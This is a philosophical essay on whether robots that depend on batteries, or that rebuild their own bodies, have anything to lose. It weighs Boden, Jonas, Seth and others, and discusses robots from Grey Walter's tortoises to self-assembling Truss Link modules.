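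Researchers in artificial life have split in much the same way. The philosopher Mark Bedau reports that some of them consider lifelike software genuinely alive, while others, including Pattee, ridicule the idea that a computer simulation could be. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) found neither a convincing example of a living system in software nor a hard argument that life cannot be modelled as a computation. A functionalist can hope for a convincing example. But the robot on the cable already depends on a real energy supply, which its visits to the charger do nothing to maintain.

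## Does running out of energy matter to the machine?

A robot with a real battery can run out of energy, and it can prevent this by going to a charger. Whether running out is bad for the robot is a separate question. The usual argument that it isn't bad starts from the limited effects of an empty battery. The motors stop, but the body stays whole, and anyone with a charger can start the robot again. The argument's conclusion is fairly sound, but two of the reasons people give for it are not.

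### Three meanings of "metabolism"

Boden distinguishes three meanings of "metabolism", each describing a different way of needing energy. The weakest is energy dependence. One of her examples is the Digital Reserve, a network of computers on which the biologist Tom Ray released strings of self-copying code that compete for unused memory. Ray regards the project as an experiment in creating new forms of life. The code depends on energy, since unplugging all the computers would destroy it, but no string has any energy of its own.

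A stronger meaning adds an individual store of energy, which the creature spends on its activities. Grey Walter's tortoises stored energy in batteries. A simulated animal doesn't qualify, because its "energy level" is only a number. The energy moves the creature's body around, and under this meaning it doesn't matter how that body came to exist.

Biologists normally use a still stronger sense of "metabolism", which also covers the energy that builds and maintains the body. The bacterium in sugary water has a metabolism in this sense, because it uses the sugar to rebuild itself as well as to swim. Organisms use energy from food to make a few substances, such as the well-known ATP, that can power many different processes in the cell. They also store surplus energy for when food is short, and must get rid of waste. Boden thinks all this requires complex biochemistry, and that drawing electricity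 from a plug or a battery is no substitute.

Boden writes that the tortoises Elmer and Elsie stopped what they were doing every so often to recharge. There is no record that either of them ever did, so Ferdinand, which recharged itself from wall sockets, is a better example. The mistake doesn't affect her classification, because she allows a creature's energy to be either "assigned to it" or collected by the creature. The tortoises carried batteries, so they fit the classification whoever charged them. But on this wording, a clockwork mouse also has an individual store of energy, in its spring. Boden accepts that robots like the tortoises could count as alive if life required only such a store, which seems a good reason to require more.

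Neither the tortoises nor Ferdinand had a metabolism in the strong sense. People built their bodies, and the current from their batteries never made or replaced any of their parts. This also makes it odd to say that they die. Boden says that when a creature has used up its stored energy and cannot get more, its activities stop and it dies. Yet one of the Johns Hopkins machines reportedly ran again in the 1970s, years after the project had ended, because someone had charged it.

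### Jonas on torpedoes and need

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas used a similar contrast between organisms and machines to explain why things matter to organisms. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had argued that behaviour is purposeful when feedback guides it towards a goal, so a torpedo that homes in on a ship has a purpose. Jonas replied, in a chapter criticising cybernetics in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), that the torpedo serves a purpose but has none of its own. The navy wants to sink the ship, while the torpedo gains nothing by hitting it and is destroyed in the process.

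A machine that steered towards a charger would gain something from success, but Jonas's objection would still apply, because he thought that connecting a sensor to a motor leaves out need. Unlike a feedback machine, which exists even at rest, an organism has to keep going to exist.

Di Paolo's review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas* explains where this need comes from. An organism constantly replaces its matter. Jonas calls its independence from any particular collection of particles freedom, but the organism can never stop taking in new ones. Animals can also move, using energy stored by their metabolism, to look for distant food. Reaching it takes time, and Jonas places the origin of emotion in this interval between needing something and getting it. Need develops into desire and fear, and satisfaction into relief.

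On this view, a machine that seeks goals is still far from one that generates values. Di Paolo writes that the machine's purposes come from elsewhere and "do not feed back into its constitution". When Ferdinand reached a socket, it refilled its battery, but the electricity did not become part of its body. A fox that eats a rabbit gets both energy for the next hunt and material for its muscles.

In *Interactive Knowing*, Bickhard uses physics to draw a similar distinction, between things that last when left alone and things that last only through exchange with their surroundings. A robot can sit in a cupboard for a year at or near equilibrium, but an active bacterium that reached equilibrium would no longer be a bacterium.

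### The argument from reversible shutdown

Together, these ideas support an argument that needing energy does not by itself give a robot a stake in getting it, though none of the three philosophers makes the argument in quite this form.

1. When a robot's battery runs out, the robot stops but its body stays intact.
2. Recharging the battery restores the robot to what it was before.
3. An empty battery therefore interrupts the robot's activity without ending the robot.
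4. A designer, not the robot, set the limit that makes an empty battery count as a failure.
5. A system has a stake in its energy supply only if losing the supply would end the system, or if the loss is bad by some standard of the system's own.
6. The need for energy alone therefore gives the robot no stake.

On this argument, running out of energy could matter to a robot if it ended the robot's existence or counted as failure by the robot's own standard. The first is supposedly ruled out because the robot's body stays intact, and the second because the standard comes from its designer.

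### Robots that power loss can destroy

Running out of energy can damage some robots' bodies. A drone whose battery fails 20 metres up hits the ground at about 70 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. A Mars rover has to keep its electronics warm, and during a long power failure the cold can damage them beyond repair.

The rover is the more interesting case because it uses some of its energy to protect its body with heaters. Its warmth is also far from equilibrium, lasting only while the rover keeps producing heat. It therefore has a little of what Boden requires for metabolism in the strong sense. But a heater can only protect a circuit board, not make a new one. People also did much of the work of keeping the heaters powered. In winter, NASA's drivers on Earth parked the rover Spirit on slopes that tilted its solar panels towards the sun.

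The fact that losing power could destroy a drone or a rover isn't enough to give it a stake. If a house's heating fails in a hard frost, the pipes burst and the ceilings come down. That is worse than anything an empty battery did to Ferdinand, but the loss is the owner's and not the house's. The argument is only that a robot with no standard of its own needs to face destruction in order to have one. Drones and rovers do face destruction, so someone who thinks they have nothing to lose needs a reason beyond this argument.

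The danger of running out of energy may come from where these machines happen to be. A drone that lands before its battery runs out can sit on a shelf for years, and a rover in a warm museum needs no heater. A mouse can't survive a year without food anywhere, although some organisms can shut down almost completely.

### Spores, frogs and interrupted lives

Stopping and restarting may not be peculiar to machines. Boden accepts that seeds and spores frozen or entombed for centuries may have stopped metabolising altogether, though some minimal metabolism may have continued. People already speak of "suspended animation", and they don't regard a spore as dead if it could metabolise again under suitable conditions.

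Some animals come close to shutting down and restarting. The North American wood frog freezes in winter and its heart stops, then it thaws and revives in spring. It still has something to lose when a snake chases it in summer, so a robot's ability to restart isn't evidence that the robot has nothing to lose.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela would reject the comparison with spores. They define a living thing by autopoiesis, its continuous production of itself, and say that an organism loses its identity and dies when this stops. By that definition, robots would again differ sharply from living things, since nothing alive could stop and restart. But if a spore's chemistry had really stopped in the ice, Maturana and Varela would have to say that the organism died and that whatever later grew from the spore was a different one. Boden's view is easier to accept, and it doesn't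 make the spore's status depend on whether a few reactions continued in the ice.

Interruptions can also be bad without doing any damage. Suppose a surgeon keeps a patient unconscious for a month for the hospital's convenience, and the patient wakes in perfect health. She has still lost a month in which she had things to do and people to see. Recharging restores a robot, but that rules out only lasting damage. We would also need to know whether there was anything the robot cared about doing in the time it spent switched off.

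A better contrast between the robot and the spore is how much preparation each needs before it shuts down. A bacterium that forms a spore spends hours building a tough coat and drying out its core, and when the spore germinates, it repairs the DNA damage that built up while it was dormant. A bacterium that runs out of energy without this preparation begins to deteriorate. A robot needs no preparation, and if it loses power halfway across a corridor, it will be much the same a month later. This difference supports Bickhard's contrast between things that need upkeep and things that don't, but it has nothing to do with whether the robot or the spore can restart.

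### Is the robot its body or its activity?

Someone could accept that the body survives but argue that the robot is an activity the body supports, as a flame is an activity supported by a candle. When a candle goes out, the wax and wick remain and a match can relight them, but the flame has ended. If the robot that needs energy is like the flame, an empty battery does end it.

Bickhard's account gives this objection some support. He calls a system "recursively self-maintenant" if, like the bacterium, it keeps itself going by switching between activities as its circumstances change. Ferdinand kept running by switching between driving and charging according to the state of its battery. If we treat the running as the system, it seems to meet that description. In that case, the low-charge signal had a function, because it contributed to the running.

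This objection shows that the robot's activity has functions, but not that the robot has a stake. Bickhard says a self-maintaining system need not have "an intrinsic interest in its own existence". His point is that whether the system continues makes a difference to the rest of the world. A flame makes such a difference, since it may light a room or burn down a house. So does a boulder that dams a stream, though the boulder needs no upkeep. Making a difference to the world can't be what gives something a stake, because the boulder would then have one too.

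Mossio and Bich set a stricter standard. They argue that a living system determines itself, because the effects of its activity help to determine the conditions of its own existence. A circular process isn't enough for this. The system's parts must channel its processes, as blood vessels channel blood, and must depend on one another for their existence. Ferdinand's motors took it to a socket, and the socket powered the motors, so there was a circle. But its motors and arm didn't produce each other, and each would have lasted just as well apart.

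### Who set the limit?

Saying that a designer set the robot's limit conflates two limits. A programmer chooses the charge at which the robot turns back to recharge, perhaps 20 per cent, and can easily change it in software. The voltage at which the motors stop depends on the motors and the battery. Designers chose those parts, but once the parts are chosen, reprogramming the robot can't change that voltage.

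Di Paolo's simulated robots, which adapted to inverted vision, show how arbitrary a programmed limit can be. He selected robots that kept their neurons within bounds while approaching lights. He could equally have selected robots that kept to the same bounds while avoiding lights, so the bounds did not make light good for the robots. An empty battery is less arbitrary, because a robot without charge can neither approach lights nor avoid them.

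Even so, a limit doesn't have to come from the system itself for crossing it to be bad for the system. Natural selection, rather than the rat, set the range of body temperatures that a rat can survive, and freezing is still bad for the rat.

Hunger is bad for broiler chickens even though their appetites serve their breeders' purposes. Breeders selected the birds for rapid growth, and with it a large appetite, because people want cheap meat. The chickens are a counterexample to a reply that defenders of the argument may make, which is that a robot's limits serve its owner, whereas a rat's limits don't serve anyone else because natural selection has no purposes.

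Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that self-production alone gives an organism only one boundary, between continuing and disintegrating. For things to go better or worse for the organism while it is still alive, it also needs what he calls adaptivity, the ability to tell, in some circumstances, whether it is heading towards or away from that boundary, and to act to turn back.

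A robot that checks its battery and returns to its charger in time does something very like this. It responds to a trend before the trend becomes a disaster, which a simple self-producing cell that can't regulate itself could not do. But running out of charge would stop the robot's activity without destroying its body, so on Di Paolo's account the robot has only half of what it needs. The same would be true if the robot had set its own threshold by trial and error. The complaint about designers therefore adds nothing to the objection that the robot's body doesn't depend on its charge.

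### Does having a function mean having a good?

A robot might still have a standard of its own if its parts have functions. According to one family of theories, which the philosopher Ruth Millikan did much to develop, a part's function is the effect for which earlier parts of its kind were selected. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping it.

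These theories can easily cover robots. Suppose a company tests several docking routines for a vacuum cleaner, keeps the one that reliably finds the charger, and copies it into a million machines. The routine's function is now to get the robot charged, and a machine that keeps missing its dock is malfunctioning. That judgment depends on why the company kept the routine, so it isn't just an observer's opinion.

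But a malfunction need not be bad for the thing that malfunctions. If a corkscrew is too blunt to open a bottle, only the person using it is worse off. A pacemaker carries its own store of energy, and the patient's life may depend on it, but a flat battery is bad for the patient, not for the pacemaker.

In living things too, a trait can serve its function without benefiting the organism that has it. Natural selection favoured the honeybee's barbed sting because it defends the colony, but when a bee stings a mammal, the sting tears out of the bee's body and the bee dies.

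Bickhard separates this historical notion of function from his own, which he describes as usefulness to a particular system. A parasite's heartbeat is functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host. His notion is closer to something being good for a system, because it depends on which system the process helps, but even a candle flame has functions of this kind.

Maturana and Varela go further and deny that processes inside a living body have functions. Boden reports that they reserve the word "function" for things people design for a purpose. On this view, a robot's charging circuit has a function and a bee's heart doesn't, but few people would conclude that the robot has more to lose than the bee.

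### What survives

Recharging generally restores a robot, but the examples of frogs and spores show that this doesn't help the argument. The claim about designers has to be dropped. The remaining argument starts from the fact that most robots, though not all, survive an empty battery. For robots that survive, neither the need for charge nor the function of a charging circuit provides a standard by which stopping is bad for them. If such a robot has a stake in staying charged, the stake must come from something other than its need for energy.

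This leaves open whether metabolism gives organisms something to lose. Jonas thought that it does, and that we know this from our own experience. We are living bodies and we experience concern, so we can recognise it in other organisms, whereas, in Di Paolo's summary of Jonas, "a disembodied god may still harbour doubts". That gives us good reason to think a dog feels concern, but much weaker reason to think a bacterium does, since it has so little else in common with us. Showing that sugar matters to a bacterium is harder than showing that a battery gives a robot nothing to lose. *Living systems* criticises later philosophers who give self-production a central role in explaining the mind, including Di Paolo and, in his later work, Varela.

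### Not alive, no interests, no feelings

Different evidence supports each of the conclusions that a robot is not alive, that it has no interests, and that it feels nothing, though people often treat the three as one.

If life requires metabolism in the strong sense, there is a strong case that existing robots are not alive. Boden (2003), in *Alien life*, describes metabolism as biochemical fine-tuning and concludes that its strong sense excludes robots with no biochemistry. She does not require the chemistry to be carbon-based, so a future machine with an unfamiliar chemistry could qualify. An EcoBot contains living bacteria, but that doesn't make its motors and circuits alive. Someone who required only an individual store of energy would count Ferdinand as alive, but would have to explain why the clockwork mouse isn't alive too.

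A robot could have interests even if its survival were not at risk. A machine that could feel pain would have an interest in avoiding it, even if its body were solid steel and would last a thousand years, just as a toothache is bad for a person even when it doesn't threaten her life.

Interests might also arise from patterns of behaviour. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could have an identity of their own, beyond that of the organism. Smoking might be an example, since the habit lasts because the smoker keeps practising it, even though it harms the smoker's body. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also look for norms in behaviour, and treat error as a failure of coordination among goals and ways of acting. They apply this to a well-known experiment in which infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place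 often reach there again, even after watching someone hide it in another.

A robot with habits like these might be able to fail by a standard of its own, but that wouldn't automatically give it a stake in keeping its battery charged. A smoker's habit fades without practice, but if the robot stored its habits in a memory chip that holds data without power, they would still be there after a year in a cupboard.

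The argument from reversible shutdown is even less relevant to feeling. Boden says that the norns in the game *Creatures* neither enjoy their lives nor suffer, and in the next sentence that they contain no actual glucose and no actual metabolism. Both statements are very likely true, but the second shows that the norns can't suffer only if feeling requires a metabolism. An oak has a metabolism and probably feels nothing, so metabolism isn't enough for feeling. Functionalists and followers of Jonas disagree about whether feeling can exist without it.

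Man and Damasio's theory would supply part of the connection between needing energy and feeling, since it treats feelings as expressions of how well a vulnerable body is doing. If they are right, a robot whose body hardly needs looking after has little to have feelings about. Under other theories, the first thing to examine would be the controller. Ferdinand's controller was only a network of logic gates. That simplicity is a better reason to think Ferdinand felt nothing than its frame's ability to survive a flat battery, because a robot with a far more complex controller could have the same frame and battery.

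## Would a machine that had to maintain its own body be different?

The argument from reversible shutdown relies on a robot's body staying intact when its battery runs out, but a machine that had to keep rebuilding its body would deteriorate without power. Some scientists and philosophers think such a machine would come closer to having feelings. Engineers have built robots that can replace some of their own parts, but only with parts that people have made.

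### How a cell makes itself

In self-production, a system's parts carry out the processes that make and replace those parts. A bacterium produces its own membrane in this way. Enzymes inside the cell turn material from food into fatty molecules called lipids, which become part of the membrane. Without the membrane, the enzymes and their ingredients would drift apart and the reactions that make lipids would stop. Enzymes also break down, and the cell makes new ones with machinery that it has also made.

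In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth contrasts cells with factories. A car factory turns raw materials into cars, but it does not produce itself.

A cell is also precarious, meaning its parts and processes would decay if its own activity stopped renewing them. Suppose 5 per cent of a cell's working parts break down every hour and the cell normally replaces them as fast as they fail. If the replacement stops, only about 29 per cent of the parts still work a day later. A robot in storage that lost 5 per cent of its working parts a year would take 24 years to reach the same state. On these figures, the cell and the robot follow the same decay curve at very different speeds, so the difference looks like one of degree.

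However, many robot parts wear out from use. The motors that Roamer wore out, for example, would have lasted longer if it had stood still. A cell, by contrast, falls apart when it stops working. This looks more like a difference in kind, although some robot parts, such as batteries and rubber, also age even when they aren't used.

Whether a machine makes its own parts is also a matter of degree. A 3D printer may be able to print its own plastic brackets but not its motors or chips. Living things don't make everything they need, either. Human cells cannot make nine of the amino acids in their proteins, so people have to get these from food. But the cells do assemble the proteins, including the ones that carry out the assembly. A robot that swaps a broken module for a spare makes none of its parts. A hermit crab doesn't make the empty shell it moves into, but it does grow its own body.

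### Robots that absorb other robots

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots made of bars that can join together. The robots can pick up loose bars and drop ones that have stopped working. The project comes from Hod Lipson's group at Columbia University, and *Science Advances* published the paper in 2025. A practical reason for the work, according to Columbia Engineering, is that people will not be able to maintain all the robots that society comes to depend on.

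Each bar, called a Truss Link, weighs 280 grams and has two motors that can stretch it from 28 to 43 centimetres. A magnetic ball at each end turns freely, so it can line up with the magnets of other links from a wide range of angles. To detach, the link pulls the magnet back inside its shell until the attraction is too weak to hold.

The researchers set two conditions for what they call robot metabolism. The robot must grow without physical help from any outside system, except other robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material, and the material must come as robots or robot parts. Under these conditions, people can supply finished modules. Boden's strong sense of metabolism is much stricter because it requires the body to produce itself.

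The main demonstration used seven links on a carpeted track 3.9 metres long. Six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined to make a flat diamond with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge and folded up against an obstacle to become a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a ten-degree slope.

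A person controlled the links in every physical experiment, using a keyboard to move them individually or start prewritten movements. Forming the tetrahedron was still difficult. Over 37 attempts, the researchers moved the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

The researchers ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, with random motor commands, to estimate how often the shapes would form by chance. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of them, partly because the starting positions matched those in the physical experiment. The tetrahedron never appeared. Wyder and colleagues conclude that it would have appeared in a longer test, and that the links could therefore "grow" even if they moved at random. But the operator's success shows only that the links can form a tetrahedron,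 not how often they would without guidance. Since none formed in 2,000 runs, the rate is probably below about 0.15 per cent, and it could be far lower.

The links could also recover from some accidents. The researchers drove three different shapes off a 30-centimetre ledge so that some of the magnets came apart on landing. With the operator steering, each shape reassembled itself at least once. Other attempts failed, and in some, links rolled away down the slope. The falls had separated the links without breaking them, so the links were reconnecting rather than repairing damage.

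Another experiment came closer to replacing a failed part. The researchers had programmed each link to contract and let go when its battery fell below a critical level, which they compare to the programmed death of cells. A tetrahedron attached itself to a fresh link and then shed the old link it had been using as a walking stick, which rolled away. The tetrahedron toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the new link and was walking with it about six minutes after the start. The operator seems to have triggered the old link's "death" with a command. Someone could also revive a link that had run flat, because its batteries are removable.

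One robot could also help build another. A tetrahedron on a raised platform lowered its walking stick through a slot and lifted a group of links so that they could close into a second tetrahedron. The researchers tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and the final one worked three times in ten. Some failures came from operator error, and others from low batteries or lost Wi-Fi.

People charged the batteries and made all the links, each containing more than $200 of materials. The connectors carry no power, so a fresh link brings a charged battery but cannot share the charge with neighbouring links.

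Wyder and colleagues compare their modules to the 20 or so amino acids that make up countless proteins. But a Truss Link already contains motors, batteries and a small computer, so it is more like a cell that cannot make another cell. When one robot absorbs another, the total number of links stays the same, and it falls whenever a link breaks. The self-sustaining "robot ecology" that the researchers hope for would therefore need a steady supply of new links, whereas bacteria in sugary water make more bacteria from the sugar and other nutrients.

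### Materials that heal

Some soft materials can repair damage without spare parts. In one common type, weak bonds hold the long molecules of a rubber together, and these bonds re-form when someone presses the two sides of a cut together. Some rubbers need heat to do this. Other materials contain droplets of liquid metal that burst where the material tears. The escaping metal can restore an electrical connection or help a circuit detect where the damage is.

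These materials could keep a soft robot working after a puncture, but this isn't self-production, because the robot makes no new rubber. The materials don't make the robot precarious either, because the repair doesn't depend on the robot's activity. A strip of the rubber would heal just as well on a workbench. A robot that had to warm its own skin to close a cut would be slightly closer to an organism, because it would use some of its energy to keep its body intact, as a Mars rover does with its heaters.

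### Would a vulnerable body feel anything?

Man and Damasio want robots to have soft, vulnerable bodies for a different reason. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* starts from the question of whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. It proposes giving the machine its own goal, self-preservation, and a body that makes this goal hard to achieve.

In engineering terms, this means building a soft body with sensors inside it and a controller that uses their readings to keep the body in a safe condition. Soft materials help because they stretch and tear gradually, so sensors can detect damage before it disables the robot, whereas a steel frame may snap with little warning. The controller would also have to learn how signals from different senses are related. It might learn, for example, that a thorn in view, pressure on the skin and a loss of air from an inflated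 limb tend to occur in sequence. The robot could then pull away as soon as its camera detected a thorn.

Man and Damasio expect these machines to work better across a range of environments. Engineers could test this by building two soft robots that differ only in whether the controller receives the damage signals, then comparing how long they last on rough ground. Man and Damasio also expect the machines to have equivalents of feelings, but this test could not confirm that, because a robot that pulls away from thorns might be acting by reflex without experiencing anything.

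Science News quotes them as writing that today's robots lack feelings because their design doesn't let them "experience that state in a mental space" ("that state" is the robot's own internal condition). More sensors would give the robot more information about its condition, but we would still need to know what turns information into experience. Even if vulnerability explains why feelings are useful to organisms that already have minds, it doesn't explain how a machine could come to have mental states.

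Their proposal also sets a weaker requirement than self-production. A soft robot could be easy to damage and work hard to avoid damage even if a factory made all its parts.

### Living bodies and experience

Tom Ziemke, who worked with Montebelli and Lowe on simulated fuel-cell robots, argues that a physical body is not enough to make a machine's surroundings mean something to it. In 2009 he and Tom Froese set out two requirements for an artificial agent that could have such meaning. Its own activity must produce and maintain it as a distinct system, and it must regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival, which Di Paolo calls adaptivity. Ordinary robots don't meet the first requirement, because their designers settle what they are before they move. Froese and Ziemke were writing about agency and meaning, so their argument is only indirectly about feeling.

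Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. By consciousness he means any experience at all. His argument begins with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guess when the signals don't match. The brain also does this with signals from inside the body, but mainly to control the body's state, by predicting a healthy state and acting to bring it about. Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad, whereas vision mainly presents us with objects in space.

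He then argues that this kind of regulation happens even in single cells. Neurons may fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from building up inside them. If so, the firing that supposedly carries out the brain's computations also helps keep the neurons working. This makes it hard to separate what a brain does from what it is made of, and a computer program that copied only the computations might leave out something important.

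In the cautious version of Seth's view, we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things. In the stronger version, consciousness depends on a living body. He considers the cautious version easier to defend, but only the stronger one rules out a conscious robot that isn't alive. Every conscious creature we know of is alive, but this gives the stronger version limited support, because these creatures also all have an evolutionary history and probably all have nervous systems. We can't tell from this pattern which of their shared features consciousness needs.

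Seth also discusses the biochemist Nick Lane's suggestion that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane gives the cell a single measure of its condition, which could be a physical basis for feeling. The bacterium's metabolism maintains this voltage, which in turn powers metabolism. A robot's battery voltage also falls when energy is short and can affect many parts at once, but it doesn't help build the battery, whereas the bacterium's voltage helps power the processes that produce the membrane maintaining it. Lane's idea is speculative, and this circular dependence is not evidence that bacteria feel anything.

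### Objections from friends and sceptics

Seth connects metabolism with perception through the free energy principle, according to which anything that continues to exist must keep its sensory signals close to what it expects. Kathryn Nave rejects this framework in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). According to New Books Network's summary of the book, she argues that the framework extends an older tradition that used stabilizing feedback to explain both guided missiles and animals. She thinks this kind of explanation is inadequate for organisms because they are inherently unstable, not merely complex.

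The feedback in Ashby's homeostat steadied four magnets that would have existed whether or not it worked, whereas a bacterium has to keep producing the parts that it keeps steady. Nave's objection therefore makes self-production even more important than Seth's argument does, although the summary presents the objection as an account of living things and their purposes, not of feeling in particular.

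Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes biological naturalism but doubts that prediction can support it. A male funnel-web spider can spend years in his den, ambushing passing prey. Staying there minimizes surprises, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out and face uncertainty to mate. A coral releases its eggs or sperm into the sea and never finds out whether it chose a good moment. Godfrey-Smith concludes that action is for getting things done, whether or not it makes an animal's sensations more predictable.

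The spider is a problem for more than Seth's theory. Godfrey-Smith points out that a male that stays in his den maintains homeostasis well but does badly in evolutionary terms. Keeping a body in good condition is therefore only part of what animal behaviour is for, and a robot that did nothing else would resemble that spider.

Boden doubts that life is strictly necessary for mind. She notes that people usually take the connection for granted, and that even philosophers who insist on it have tended not to argue for it. One possible justification is evolution. If a frog's brain state is about flies because natural selection favoured frogs that caught them, then a mind may need an evolutionary history. But it isn't clear that everything capable of the self-organisation found in life must have evolved. Even if it must have, we would still need an argument that nothing else could have a mind.

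*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) argues that only living creatures can literally have psychological states, because the psychological significance of behaviour depends on the biological nature of whatever is behaving. On that view, a robot that behaved exactly like a hungry dog would not be hungry. A functionalist would reply that this argument assumes its conclusion, unless something about the dog's biology explains why the same behaviour has a different significance in the robot.

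### Could another material do the same job?

Functionalists can accept that feeling needs a vulnerable body that maintains itself and still deny that the body has to be biological. If what matters is that the body's parts produce one another and decay unless renewed, engineers might be able to build such a body from metal, plastic or an unfamiliar chemistry.

Kleiner disagrees with Seth in *Defining Biological Naturalism*. He suspects that most of the properties Seth discusses, including self-maintenance, are unique to living things only for now. If self-maintenance gave organisms an advantage in evolution, it may be useful in machines as well. Biological naturalists must then either name the property that matters and accept that a machine might soon have it, or keep choosing whatever property machines lack at the time.

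Kleiner avoids the dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes something conscious. Engineers need a description of whatever they build, so under this definition no machine could be conscious because of its design. But the definition makes self-production irrelevant. Even if a Truss Link robot could make its own links from raw metal, its designers would have had to describe how, so its design still could not make it conscious.

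The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that if creatures with a different biochemistry could be conscious, anyone who excludes computer chips has to explain why that difference in material matters when others don't.

Seth's partial answer is that life need not be carbon-based and that an artificial system might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive", though he leaves open what would count. This brings him close to a functionalist who insists on a physical body that maintains itself. Both would still disagree with someone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness, because a simulated cell produces no actual membrane.

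For each position, the table shows what three real robots lacked if that position is correct. The entries are inferences from the positions, not quotations from the people who hold them.

| Position | Ferdinand, which recharged itself | EcoBot-III, which ran on sewage | A Truss Link robot, which exchanged a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and Damasio | A soft body and sensors for damage | Sensors for the state of its body and bacteria | A soft body, damage sensors and its own control |
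| Froese and Ziemke | A body that its own activity produces | Such a body, apart from its bacteria | Production of its links, and its own regulation |
| Seth | Life | Life in the robot itself, not only its bacteria | Life, including links that regenerate themselves |
| Nave | Parts that need constant renewal | Such parts outside its bacteria | Links that need renewal even at rest |
| Functionalists | A controller organised in the right way | A controller organised in the right way | A controller to replace the human operator |

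Boden would agree that none of the three robots is alive, but she would want a further argument before concluding that they have no minds.

We can separate vulnerability from feeling by imagining a robot with a frame and legs of ice, working in a warm room. It collects water, freezes new parts and uses them to replace the melting ones. Its frame supports the freezer that makes the frame, so to a small degree the robot produces itself. If it stops for an afternoon, most of its body melts, and recharging the battery will not restore it.

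This robot is far more precarious than Ferdinand, but its controller could be just as simple. Few people would think it dreaded melting. A functionalist would say its controller is too simple for dread, and could point out that a more complex one might be made of ordinary chips. Seth would have a further doubt, because the chips would do nothing to maintain themselves while the legs melted.
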